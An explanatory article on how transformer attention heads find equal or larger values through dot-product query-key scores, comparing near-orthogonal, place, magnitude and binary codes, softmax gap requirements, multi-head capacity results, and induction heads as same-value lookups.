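# Finding equal values and finding larger values with dot-product attention

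## How an attention head looks things up by value

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of items (words, fragments of words, numbers) and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most of its layers process each item separately, and only attention carries information from one item to another. Each attention layer in a large model runs many units, called attention heads, in parallel.

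An attention head often has to look up items by a value they carry, such as the earlier item whose value equals the current one's, or the largest number in a list. How easily it can do this depends on the vectors that represent the values. A common and roughly correct claim is that equal values are easiest to find when different values have vectors at right angles, and larger values are easiest to find when the vectors place the values along a line. Stating this claim precisely requires some definitions and several qualifications.

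### Queries, keys and scores

A head multiplies each item's vector by three learned matrices. The products are the item's query vector, its key vector and its value vector. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer circuits, give the steps that follow. To work out what one item receives from the others, the head takes the dot product of that item's query vector with the key vector of every item in view: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. That number is the score. Softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, s_L into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

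weight of item j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_L))

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

The number of entries in a query or key vector is the head dimension, d. Standard transformers divide every dot product by √d before softmax, but a head can absorb that constant into its query matrix, so "score" here means the plain dot product. "Value" alone means the number or symbol that an item stands for, and "value vector" means what a head copies from that item.

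Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the head into two parts. The QK circuit (query-key) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (output-value) determines what it writes from there. To justify the split, they imagine running the model once, recording all the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. The QK circuit alone determined the weights, and in the paper's simple attention-only models, the remaining computation is a linear function of the input tokens. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses the same division and adds a reason to study the QK circuit by itself. The OV circuit can amplify what the head has selected but can't reliably repair a wrong selection, so finding a value depends on the QK circuit.

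### The score matrix

Suppose the items carry values from 1 to n, and suppose that an item's query and key depend on its value and on nothing else. (Real vectors also carry position and a good deal more, so this is an idealisation.) Each value a then has one fixed query vector q_a, each value b has one fixed key vector k_b, and a single n-by-n table holds every score the head can ever produce:

S(a, b) = q_a · k_b

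The score matrix is the only part of the head that affects where it attends. The querying item's value selects a row, the values in the context select columns, and the head applies softmax to the entries where they meet.

The head dimension d limits which tables of scores are possible. If the query vectors are the rows of an n-by-d matrix Q and the key vectors are the rows of an n-by-d matrix K, the table of scores is S = QKᵀ. S has rank at most d, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) states this bound for the table of scores between all pairs of tokens in a vocabulary. Heads often have 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues, while a vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens.

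In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) identified this limit as a weakness of standard transformers. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to infer a linear rule from example pairs in the prompt. Across a range of model sizes, the networks failed until the head dimension was close to the input dimension.

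A limit on the table's rank does not necessarily limit what the head can find. To find the same value, the head only needs each diagonal entry to be the largest in its row. The most obvious table for this has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its rank is n, but a table of much lower rank may also work.

### Three codes

A code assigns a vector to each value. Here are three of them, written out for the values 1 to 5:

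| Value | Near-orthogonal code | Place code | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0, 0) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½, 0) | 0.6 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, ½, 1, ½) | 0.8 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, ½, 1) | 1.0 |

In a near-orthogonal code, the vectors for any two different values have a dot product close to zero. The vectors in the table, called one-hot vectors, have dot products of exactly zero, which requires one dimension per value. Yang and colleagues note that if small nonzero dot products are allowed, the number of dimensions can be proportional to the logarithm of the number of values. Neither version encodes order, since the vector for 3 is about as far from the vector for 4 as from the vector for 5.

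A place code gives each value its own region of units. These regions overlap heavily for close values and not at all for distant ones. If even neighbouring regions don't overlap, the code becomes near-orthogonal.

In a magnitude code the value is the distance along one direction, so a larger value projects further. The table uses a single dimension and divides by 5 to keep every vector within length one. Yang and colleagues mention the plain integer as the simplest representation of a number, and also its drawback: it has no upper bound, whereas the quantities inside a transformer with bounded position vectors do. Constructions therefore tend to store a fraction instead. (The thermometer code, in which value b switches on every unit up to b, is a many-dimensional relative.)

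When the head uses the same vectors for queries and keys, the three codes give different scores for the query value 3 against the keys 1 to 5. The near-orthogonal code gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The place code gives 0.25, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.25, which still peaks at 3, but keys 2 and 4 also score high. The magnitude code gives 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.60, which peaks at 5.

A head doesn't have to use the same vectors on both sides of the dot product, though, because it has separate query and key matrices. If items enter the head as one-hot vectors, those matrices can turn them into any queries and keys that fit in d dimensions. So the lookup depends on how the queries and keys encode the items, which may be quite different from how the items were encoded when they entered the head.

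### Four requests

"Find a larger value" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more than one might expect. Let the context hold the values 3, 5, 8 and 9, and let a further item, which is not itself in the context, send the query. Four requests need separating:

| Request | Attend to | Query 5 | Query 8 | Query 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-value lookup | items equal to the query | 5 | 8 | 9 |
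| Largest-value lookup | the largest item, whatever the query | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Larger-than-query lookup | all items above the query, and no others | 8 and 9 | 9 | none |
| Next-larger lookup | the smallest item above the query | 8 | 9 | none |

The four requests all give different answers for query 5, but the last three give the same answer for query 8. If an experiment used only cases like query 8, we could not tell which of those three requests a head had learned.

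To succeed on every context, the head needs a particular pattern in row a of the score matrix for each kind of lookup. Same-value lookup needs the largest entry at b = a. Largest-value lookup needs every row to rise from left to right. Larger-than-query lookup needs high entries everywhere to the right of the diagonal, close enough together that each matching item gets a share of the attention, and low entries everywhere else. Next-larger lookup has the strictest requirements. The highest entry must be at a + 1 and the entries must fall from there to n, but even the entry at n must be higher than every entry from 1 to a.

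### What softmax ignores

Adding the same number c to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, because every exponential in the numerator and denominator is multiplied by exp(c), and the factor cancels. A term that depends only on the query therefore has no effect, and attention depends only on differences between scores. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states this as a short theorem. Many transformers add a fixed bias vector to every key, which changes every score in a row by the same amount, the dot product of the query with that bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) concludes that the key bias is redundant.

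Because of this cancellation, adding a constant to each row of the score matrix can change its rank by one without changing the attention. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to tighten its bounds on how large an update a head needs during fine-tuning, because only k − 1 independent differences among k keys can affect the result.

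Terms that depend only on the *key* do change the attention weights. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, observed that in the deeper layers of image-processing transformers some items receive attention from nearly every query. They made the effect explicit by adding a learned number b to each item's scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding b multiplies the item's weight by exp(b) for every query, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Largest-value lookup needs only a term of this kind, because its answer doesn't depend on the query.

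Softmax's output also can't show that nothing matched, because the weights sum to one however low the scores are. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) makes this point in explaining why heads concentrate weight on odd places. For the two "none" entries in the table above, a model can provide a sink key, often on a start token, to take the weight.

### How large a gap softmax needs

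The score gap is the difference between the score of the wanted item and that of the best unwanted one. Suppose the context has L items, one of them wanted, and the gap is g. Every unwanted item has at most exp(−g) times the wanted item's exponential, so the weight on the wanted item is at least

1 / (1 + (L − 1) exp(−g))

Setting this to 1 − δ and solving for g gives the gap that suffices:

g = ln((L − 1)(1 − δ)/δ)

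For 99% of the weight (δ = 0.01), the formula gives a gap g of about 5.7 with 4 items in the context, 11.5 with 1,001, and 18.4 with 1,000,001. The formula is exact when all the unwanted items score exactly g below the wanted one, but a smaller gap is enough when most of them score much lower than that.

*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves a slightly looser version that also covers several wanted items together. With N unwanted items, a gap of ln(N/ε) keeps the weight outside the wanted group below ε. This is the relevant version for larger-than-query lookup, although it doesn't specify how the head divides its weight within the group. A network may not need as much as 99% of the weight on the wanted items. Yang and colleagues consider a head that looks up a single 0 or 1 and whose result is rounded by the next layer. A gap of ln(8N) is then enough in a context of at most N items, so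 a thousand items need a gap of about 9.0.

Even logarithmic growth eventually exceeds any fixed bound. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay between fixed bounds, attention must spread out as the number of items increases, and that a finite vocabulary imposes such bounds on a transformer. A head that works on short contexts can thus fail on long ones even though its code is unchanged. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval problems at the million-token scale to this spreading. One remedy it studies multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the context size.

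### What "cheap" means

Making every query vector ten times longer makes every gap between scores ten times larger without improving the code. If there were no limit on length, this scaling could make up for small gaps in any code, so we have to hold the vector lengths fixed when we compare codes.

"Cheap" will therefore have two meanings. A request is cheap in dimensions if a small head dimension can serve it. Adler counts cost this way, by adding up the key dimensions of all the heads in a layer, because computation and parameter count both scale with that total. A request is cheap in separation if it gets a large score gap from vectors of bounded length. (When the sign of the dot product has to answer yes or no for every pair of values, the margin, meaning the smallest absolute dot product, takes the place of the gap.)

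A code that uses fewer dimensions can need a longer query. With all vectors limited to length one, the one-hot code finds an equal value among the five above with a gap of 1, using five dimensions. The magnitude code, with a constant query of 1, finds the largest value using one dimension, but its gap is only 0.2 when 4 and 5 are both present. A context of 1,001 items may require a gap of 11.5, which takes a query of length 11.5 with the one-hot code and 57.5 with the magnitude code. With a hundred values instead of five, the one-hot code needs a hundred dimensions and keeps its gap of 1, while the magnitude code still needs one dimension but its gap drops to 0.01.

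## Finding the same value with near-orthogonal codes

Same-value lookup requires the largest entry in each row of the score matrix to be on the diagonal, and a near-orthogonal code ensures this almost by definition. Suppose each value has a vector of length one, the head uses that vector as both query and key, and the dot product of any two different values' vectors is at most some small number ε. Then every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is at most ε, so the score matrix is close to the identity and every row has a score gap of at least 1 − ε. If the head makes its queries β times longer, the gap becomes at least β(1 − ε). This bound is the same for every value and doesn't shrink as the number of values grows, provided that ε stays fixed.

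The vectors need to have equal lengths. If the query and the right key both have length 1, their dot product is 1. A wrong key of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the query would score 1.2, which is higher. When all the vectors have the same length, no key can score higher than the right one, because the dot product of two vectors of a given length is largest when they are identical.

What remains is the cost in dimensions, which random vectors can keep far below one per value.

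### Random signs

Adler builds a near-orthogonal code from coin flips:

1. For each of the m values, draw a signature, which is a list of d_k entries (d_k is the head dimension), each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Use the signature of value b as the key of b.
3. As the query, use the signature of the value that the head should find. For same-value lookup, this is the querying item's own signature.

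When the query and key match, each entry is multiplied by itself and contributes 1, so the score is exactly d_k. When they don't match, the score is a sum of d_k terms that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, which has mean zero and standard deviation √d_k. Making d_k four times larger therefore makes the matching score four times larger, but the typical size of a non-matching score only twice as large.

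With many values, some pairs will have unusually large overlaps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, a given wrong score reaches d_k/2 with probability at most exp(−d_k/8). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of different values, so the expected number of bad pairs, those whose score reaches d_k/2, is below (m²/2) exp(−d_k/8). At d_k = 16 ln m this is less than one half, so more than half of all draws have no bad pair. With a larger multiple of log m, Adler gets the probability of any bad pair below 1/m³. Squaring the number of values only doubles the required dimension. The largest wrong score over all pairs is of order √(d_k log m), somewhat above the √d_k of a typical pair.

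Because the guarantee covers every pair of values, it also covers every context. Leaving values out of the context only removes competitors.

The scores of non-matching keys don't have to be near zero, as long as they are nearly equal. *Some upper and lower bounds on PSD-rank* (2014) uses random 0/1 vectors of length ℓ, whose dot product is near ℓ/2 for a matching pair and near ℓ/4 for any other pair. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the shared ℓ/4 has no effect. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) shifts queries and keys in opposite directions along one extra axis. This lowers every score by the same amount, and each query still gives almost all its attention to its own group of keys.

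### A thousand values in 64 dimensions

Take m = 1,000 and d_k = 64. The matching score is 64 and a typical wrong score is about 8 in size, so the typical overlap is 8/64 = 1/8. But each query is compared with 999 wrong keys, and the highest-scoring one matters most. The usual estimate for the largest overlap is √(2 ln 999 / 64), or about 0.46, which corresponds to a wrong score of about 30. This estimate is a little high, since an exact coin-flip calculation gives a median score of 26, or an overlap of 0.41. Over all 499,500 pairs, the same estimate gives 0.64, so even the value with the smallest gap should have a gap of about 0.36.

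Let β be the factor that multiplies the dot products of length-one vectors before softmax. If all 1,000 values are in the context, putting 99% of the weight on the matching value requires a gap of 11.5, by the formula in the previous section. With an overlap of 0.46, the gap is 0.54β, so β = 21.5 is enough.

That calculation greatly overestimates the β required because it treats all 999 wrong keys as if they tied at the worst overlap. Their overlaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/8, so the average of exp(β × overlap) is about exp(β²/128). The condition for 99% of the weight becomes β − β²/128 = 11.5, which gives β ≈ 12.8. With one-hot vectors, β would be 11.5, so encoding 1,000 values in 64 dimensions requires about a tenth more scale for a typical query.

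Vectors of 64 signs have length 8, so their plain dot products give β = 64, which is more than enough. The standard division by √d_k reduces β to 8. The right key then gets about 64% of the weight when all 1,000 values are present, and about 99% when the context holds 16 items. A head can correct the shortfall with 1,000 values by making its queries 1.6 times longer.

Adler's theorem for softmax attention keeps both the sign vectors and the division by √d_k, so the gap he can guarantee is ½√d_k. This gap has to exceed the logarithm of the context length, so his construction uses d_k proportional to (log m)² instead of log m. He leaves open whether softmax attention needs the extra factor of log m. In the simple case above, it doesn't if the head can lengthen its queries.

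Sixty-four is a realistic number of dimensions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) measured the queries and keys of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 128-dimensional heads, and found that about 50 to 60 directions account for 90% of their energy. But the heads use those directions for everything they do, and value lookup may be only a small part of that.

### Binary codes matched bit by bit

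A code can use even fewer dimensions if it tolerates large overlaps. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) sets the weights of a transformer by hand so that it simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer with a tape. To read a tape cell, a head has to find the item with the same position number. Bates writes positions in binary, which takes log₂ T bits (rounded up) for T positions, and the score is the number of matching bits. A wrong position can differ from the right one by a single bit, so Bates multiplies all scores by 9,999 to make softmax put practically all the weight on the best match. An extra null key supplies a default output when no position matches, as a sink key would.

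Yang and colleagues note that if bits are written as +1 and −1, two lists of m bits are equal exactly when their dot product is m. Ten bits are enough for 1,000 values. Equal lists then have a dot product of 10, and lists that differ in one bit have a dot product of 8. If the vectors are scaled to length one, these become 1 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2.

| Code for 1,000 values | Dimensions | Gap at length one | Scale β for 99% of the weight |
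|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 | 11.5 |
| Random signs | 64 | about 0.54 | about 12.8 |
| Binary | 10 | 0.2 | about 34.5 |

The last column assumes that every value is in the context once. A scale of 34.5 is enough for the binary code because only ten codes differ from the query's in just one bit. Calculating the scale from the gap alone would give 57.5.

Reducing the code from 1,000 dimensions to 64 requires only a slightly larger scale, but reducing it from 64 to 10 nearly triples the required scale. The binary code also produces odd errors if the scale is too low. For example, 512 differs from 0 in one bit and from 511 in all ten, so a head matching 512 would put some attention on 0 and almost none on 511.

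### How few dimensions can work

Welch proved a basic limit on overlap in 1974, in a paper on signals that *Optimally Perturbed Identity Matrices of Rank 2* (2019) cites. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) gives a bound of the same form. If m vectors of length one in d dimensions have overlaps of at most ε, and ε is below 1/√d, then

m ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

For 1,000 vectors in 64 dimensions, the worst overlap must be at least 0.121. Vectors of random signs have a *typical* overlap of 1/8, almost equal to this bound, but their worst overlap is several times larger. A carefully designed code might therefore do much better than random signs on the worst pair.

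When m is much larger than d, Alon's bound from 2009 is more informative. In the form that *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* uses, it requires

d ≥ c · log m / (ε² log(1/ε))

for some constant c. Random signs need d proportional to log m / ε², so they come within a factor of log(1/ε) of the best possible. The theorem is about symmetric matrices, and a head with different query and key codes has an asymmetric score matrix. But averaging a matrix with its transpose at most doubles the rank, so the bound survives up to a factor of two. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) also relies on the logarithmic minimum: an approximation to the N-by-N identity has a rank of at least a constant times log N.

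The number of dimensions a code needs depends heavily on how much overlap the head can tolerate. For 1,000 values and a worst overlap of 0.5, the estimate used above gives about 105 random signs. For a worst overlap of 0.1, it gives about 2,600, more than the 1,000 dimensions of one-hot vectors. If every overlap is at most 1/m, the score matrix has full rank, so the code needs as many dimensions as there are values.

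These are limits on overlap, and a lookup can succeed with large overlaps, as the binary code does. (The best margin for equality over all codes is a separate calculation.)

### Any pairing works as well as equality

In the third step of Adler's construction, the query is the signature of the value the head should find. For a value a, the query could equally be the signature of some other value π(a), where π is a permutation, a rule that gives no two values the same target. The score matrix is then the same near-identity matrix with its rows in a different order, so its rank, overlaps and gaps are unchanged.

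Near-orthogonal codes suit exact matching to a known target. For equality, the target is the value itself. Another case is π(a) = a + 1, which sends 5 to 6, but this permutation doesn't implement next-larger lookup. If the query is 5 and the context contains 3, 5, 8 and 9, there is no 6 to match, and 8 gets about the same score as 3.

Equality does have an advantage once the items' vectors are themselves compressed. Let d_model be the number of entries in each item's input vector to the head, and suppose these vectors are near-orthogonal. To find equal values, the head can use the same random projection for its query and key matrices. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, so equal values still score high, and a single head with d_k proportional to log m is enough. The matrices store no information about individual values, and they would also work for new values with near-orthogonal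 vectors.

An arbitrary permutation has to be stored in the weights, and Adler proves a lower bound by counting. Suppose a layer must be able to store any set of m′ pairs among m items. Its heads have a total key dimension D_K, the number of heads times d_k, and their query and key matrices contain 2 · d_model · D_K parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can't have more distinct settings than those bits allow, and it needs at least one setting for every possible set of pairs. Taking logarithms gives a D_K of at least a constant times

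(m′/d_model) · log(m²/m′)

For permutations, m′ = m, and the bound is proportional to m log m / d_model. A second proof assumes bounded weights and a fixed margin between right and wrong pairs, instead of a limit on bits. Neither proof applies to equality alone, because equality is one fixed table that needn't be told apart from other tables.

### Why several narrow heads can beat one wide head

If there are more than d_model items, an item's vector can't identify it perfectly. Adler's head approximately recovers the one-hot vector by comparing the item's vector with those of all items. The result has a 1 in the right place and leakage of about 1/√d_model in every other place. The query therefore contains the right signature plus a faint copy of the signature of every other target that the head serves. The same happens to the keys.

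Suppose one head serves B items. The faint copies add up to noise of size about √(B/d_model) in each entry of the query, and equally in each entry of the key. Multiplying the two and summing over d_k entries gives a noise of about (B/d_model)√d_k in the score, with a further factor of √(log m) for the worst pair. To keep this well below the matching score of d_k, the head needs

d_k ≥ constant × (B/d_model)² × log m

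A single head that serves all m items therefore needs (m/d_model)² log m dimensions. If m/d_model heads serve d_model items each, each head needs log m dimensions, for a total of (m/d_model) log m. When m is 8 d_model, this reduces the factor in front of log m from 64 to 8. The total matches the lower bound up to a constant.

Splitting helps only if the heads' scores are not added together, because adding them is equivalent to using one wide head. In his main model, Adler takes the largest score over the heads. In the softmax version, he normalises each head's scores separately and adds the resulting attention weights. Each head's weights must sum to one, so the heads not responsible for a query spread their weight almost evenly over the context. This adds a background of about one over the context length per head, so his theorem requires contexts that are long compared with the number of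 heads. The advantage of splitting also shrinks by a factor of log m.

The comparison holds for heads built this way. Adler says he has not ruled out better designs for a single head.

### Adler's experiments

Adler trained such layers to test whether they would follow the theory. In the basic experiment, each item had a fixed random vector, and a random permutation assigned the targets. Each context contained 16 items, about half of which had their target present, and the layer was trained to classify every pair as a correct match or not. Only the query and key matrices and one threshold were trainable. He varied the number of items from 64 to 512, d_model from 16 to 64 and the number of heads from 1 to 64, with ten random seeds for each setting.

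Accuracy jumped within a narrow range of D_K. The smallest D_K that reached an F1 score of 0.99 (F1 combines missed pairs and false alarms into one number) followed

D_K ≈ 1.19 × m log m / d_model

with an R² of 0.944. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/d_model, and the heads at the threshold were narrow, with 5 to 24 dimensions each. With 256 items and a d_model of 32, one head failed at every width that he tried, while several small heads succeeded. Since each query had only one target, the extra heads can't have helped by looking at several targets at once.

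With softmax, several heads still did better than one, and the required D_K went up, as the theory predicts. Adler also had a layer retrieve a message from the target instead of judging pairs. With 64 items and a d_model of 16, the error stayed high with one head and fell with four or more. At a d_model of 32, where there is less compression, one head was competitive.

The most realistic test used a complete transformer layer and the frozen token vectors of GPT-2 small, which has a d_model of 768. Adler took the 6,144 most frequent tokens and fixed a random permutation of them. Each context had 16 slots, and each slot held the sum of two token vectors. Given a query token, the layer had to identify its target under the permutation, locate the slot containing that target, and output the other token in the slot. The task combines a stored pairing with a lookup in the context, much as induction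 heads look up what followed an earlier token.

Adler trained the layer with a D_K of 64, 128, 256 or 512 split among one, two, four or eight heads, using seven seeds per configuration and up to 100,000 steps per run. With several heads, accuracy rose with D_K and was levelling off near perfect retrieval at 512. With one head, accuracy rose between a D_K of 64 and 128, but at 256 and above many of the runs collapsed to near zero and the others stopped at about 0.81. At a D_K of 64, eight heads have only eight dimensions each, and they did worse than a split into fewer heads.

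The collapsed runs suggest that the single head does poorly partly because of training, so the result is weaker evidence about what a single head *could* store. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about same-value lookup, because Adler tested random permutations and, in the GPT-2 task, excluded queries that were their own target. Equality needs no stored table, so it should be easier than anything he measured.

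### What the code leaves out

Near-orthogonal vectors don't encode which values are close or which are larger, so when a same-value lookup fails, attention goes to arbitrary values instead of nearby ones. This is harmless for words but may be bad for quantities. Yang and colleagues similarly say that orthogonal vectors are enough for categories, but that integers may also need a sign and a magnitude so that the network can add and compare them.

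A head could still store "larger than" as a table of pairs. For 1,000 values, equality involves 1,000 pairs and "larger than" involves 499,500. In Adler's experiments on random tables with several targets per item, the required D_K grew with the number of pairs, so storing "larger than" this way would require a large D_K.

Order is much more regular than a random table, and the head could avoid storing it if the vectors' projections onto some direction increased with the values. Such a direction always exists when there are no more values than dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent, and the key matrix can pick it out. For 1,000 random vectors in 64 dimensions, there generally isn't one, and projections onto the best direction would have a correlation of only about √(64/1000), or 0.25, with the values.

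Binary codes are an exception. Weighting the ten bits by 512, 256 and so on down to 1 gives back the number, although neighbouring numbers then differ in score by only about a thousandth when the vectors are scaled to length one. Bates's simulator doesn't rely on such small differences to find the *most recent* step that wrote to a tape cell, which is the largest step number among the matching ones. It matches one more bit of the step number in each attention layer, so this search takes seven layers for a machine that runs for up to 100 steps.

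## Induction heads and copying as same-value lookups

Induction heads are the best-studied case of a trained transformer looking up equal values. They help the model continue repeated text. If the context contains "A B" and A comes up again, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 after analyzing small transformers that had only attention layers. A year later, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form suddenly and early in training, whatever the model's size, and argued that they are the main source of a language model's ability to learn from its context. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite later work attributing learning from worked examples to a different set of heads. How induction heads work is much less disputed than how much they contribute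 to learning from context.

### The circuit on a five-token sequence

In the sequence A B C A B, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses as its example, the next token should be C. Two heads in successive layers work together to predict it:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and writes a copy of that token's identity into the current position's vector.
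2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with all these copies. It attends to the position whose copy is equal to the current token, and outputs that position's own token.

After the first layer, the five positions hold the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Copy of the preceding token | none | A | B | C | A |

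The query from position 5 is B. Only position 3 holds a copy of B, so the head attends there and outputs C. The earlier query from position 3 was C, which matched no copy. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no match, their induction heads attend to a special start token and write almost nothing, so the start token works as a sink key.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the circuit needs two layers because the C at position 3 initially shares no information with the later B. Aoyama and colleagues cite a proof that a single layer would need an exponentially larger hidden dimension.

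The previous-token head also looks up a known target, since position t always looks for position t − 1. Near-orthogonal codes handle this kind of fixed pairing as easily as equality. Yang and colleagues give a recipe for this step for versions of attention that put all the weight on the highest score.

### Two copies of one code

Let e_a be the vector of token a, with length one, and let R be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to whatever it copies (its OV circuit). A position with token c, preceded by token b, then holds the sum e_c + R e_b, along with information about position. Let W be the product of the induction head's query and key matrices. The part of the score that compares the current token a with a copy of b is

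S(a, b) = e_aᵀ W R e_b

If WR is a multiple λ of the identity matrix, the score becomes λ(e_a · e_b), as in a head that uses one code for both queries and keys. The induction head's match is therefore an ordinary same-value lookup, except that the two copies of the code lie in different subspaces, so W has to undo R by mapping the subspace of the copies back onto that of the tokens.

With a plain dot product (W equal to the identity), the B at position 5 would match the B at position 2, and also itself, instead of the C at position 3. The head can ignore each position's own token only because R has put the copy in a different direction. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, note that in high dimensions a random matrix sends each token's vector to a new one that is nearly orthogonal to all the originals, so a random R does this almost automatically.

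### The query-key matrix as a list of pairs

Bietti and colleagues treat the weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors so that one member of a pair retrieves the other. A pair (u, v) is stored as an outer product uvᵀ, the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of v. For the induction head, each pair consists of a token and its own copy:

W = Σ_k e_k (R e_k)ᵀ

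Substituting this into the score gives

S(a, b) = Σ_k (e_a · e_k)(R e_k · R e_b)

When a = b, the term with k = a contributes about 1. When a and b differ, every term contains at least one dot product between the vectors of different tokens, and for random vectors in d dimensions these dot products are about 1/√d in size. The stored pairs therefore interfere little with each other, because their vectors are nearly orthogonal.

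If this sum covers only a few tokens, the head matches only those tokens. If it covers many more random vectors than there are dimensions, the sum of the products e_k e_kᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity. W is then close to a multiple of Rᵀ, and the head also matches tokens that were not in the sum.

Bietti and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour in training. They generated sequences from the letter statistics of Shakespeare, using an alphabet of 65 characters. In each sequence, a few trigger characters were always followed by an output character chosen at random for that sequence, so a model could predict the output only by finding the trigger's earlier occurrence. Two-layer transformers got more than 99% of these predictions right when the triggers were the same in all sequences and 95% when they varied, while one-layer transformers got about 55%. The second-layer head responded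 only to the trigger characters when these were fixed, as if matching against a list, and to every repeated character when they varied.

To check the account one matrix at a time, they then trained a simplified model with token and position vectors frozen at random values in 128 dimensions. For each trained matrix, they measured how often the highest-scoring partner of a token or position was correct. The matrix that turns the second head's result into a prediction had to be learned first, and it could be learned while attention was still almost uniform. Training only the query-key matrices achieved nothing. The second layer's match was also easier to learn before the first layer's than after. With all three matrices trained, the model became almost perfectly accurate.

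So gradient descent can find the sum of outer products. But the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn near-orthogonal vectors, because the frozen random vectors were near-orthogonal from the start.

### How the match forms during training

Muşat and colleagues trained a more ordinary network, with two attention layers of one head each, learned token vectors and a vocabulary of 32. They rewrote its weights as tables of scores between tokens and positions. In the first layer, the strongest entries were just off the diagonal of the position table, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer, the strongest entries were on the diagonal of the table that pairs the current token with the tokens the first layer retrieved. Apart from some noise, this table is the score matrix λI of an equality lookup.

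For a simplified network, they also proved that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training. In experiments, only three of these became large: one for attending to the previous token, one for the match and one for the output. When they let only these three change, the network learned in almost the same way but slightly faster.

The model learns the output first, then the match, then the previous-token head, which is the same order Bietti and colleagues found. The match can be learned before the previous-token head because an untrained first layer averages over everything up to the current position, so each vector already contains a faint copy of the preceding token. With N pairs in the context, the copy's strength is proportional to 1/N. The gradient for the match is proportional to 1/N², so the time until the complete circuit emerges grows with N². This proof assumes exactly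 orthogonal input vectors.

In real text, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts make induction heads appear after *fewer* updates. With B sequences per update and C tokens per sequence, their fitted formula is

updates until emergence ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The two results probably differ because Muşat and colleagues ask one question per sequence, so a longer context only adds distractors. In ordinary text, a longer context also adds more predictions and more repeated word pairs. When Aoyama and colleagues varied the rate of repetition at a fixed context size, more repeated pairs led to stronger induction heads but didn't change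 when they appeared. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

### Testing for a match

The most common test for induction heads uses random repeated tokens. Aoyama and colleagues take 50 random tokens, repeat them in the same order, and measure a head's attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence. The average is the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues introduced. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by relying on common word sequences.

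Other tests examine the weights directly. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, multiply the second head's query-key matrix by the first head's OV matrix, which gives the product WR from above. Their diagonal score is

z = (mean of the diagonal entries − mean of all entries) / standard deviation of all entries

A high diagonal score means that WR resembles a multiple of the identity plus noise. A second measure, the token matching ratio, is the fraction of tokens that score highest against their own copies. In a two-layer model trained on sequences with a repeated segment, the diagonal score jumped at around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy correctly on sequences with longer repeats and different token frequencies from those in training. Models needed varied training data to learn this general rule. With fewer than about 740 distinct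 repeated segments, they failed to learn it within 20,000 steps, although they could memorise a small set of segments.

Elhage and colleagues tested for matching using the eigenvalues of the table of scores. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. Random tables have positive and negative eigenvalues about equally often, but those of the induction heads were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers cautioned that this shows matching only on average, since a table with positive eigenvalues can still give some tokens a negative score with themselves.

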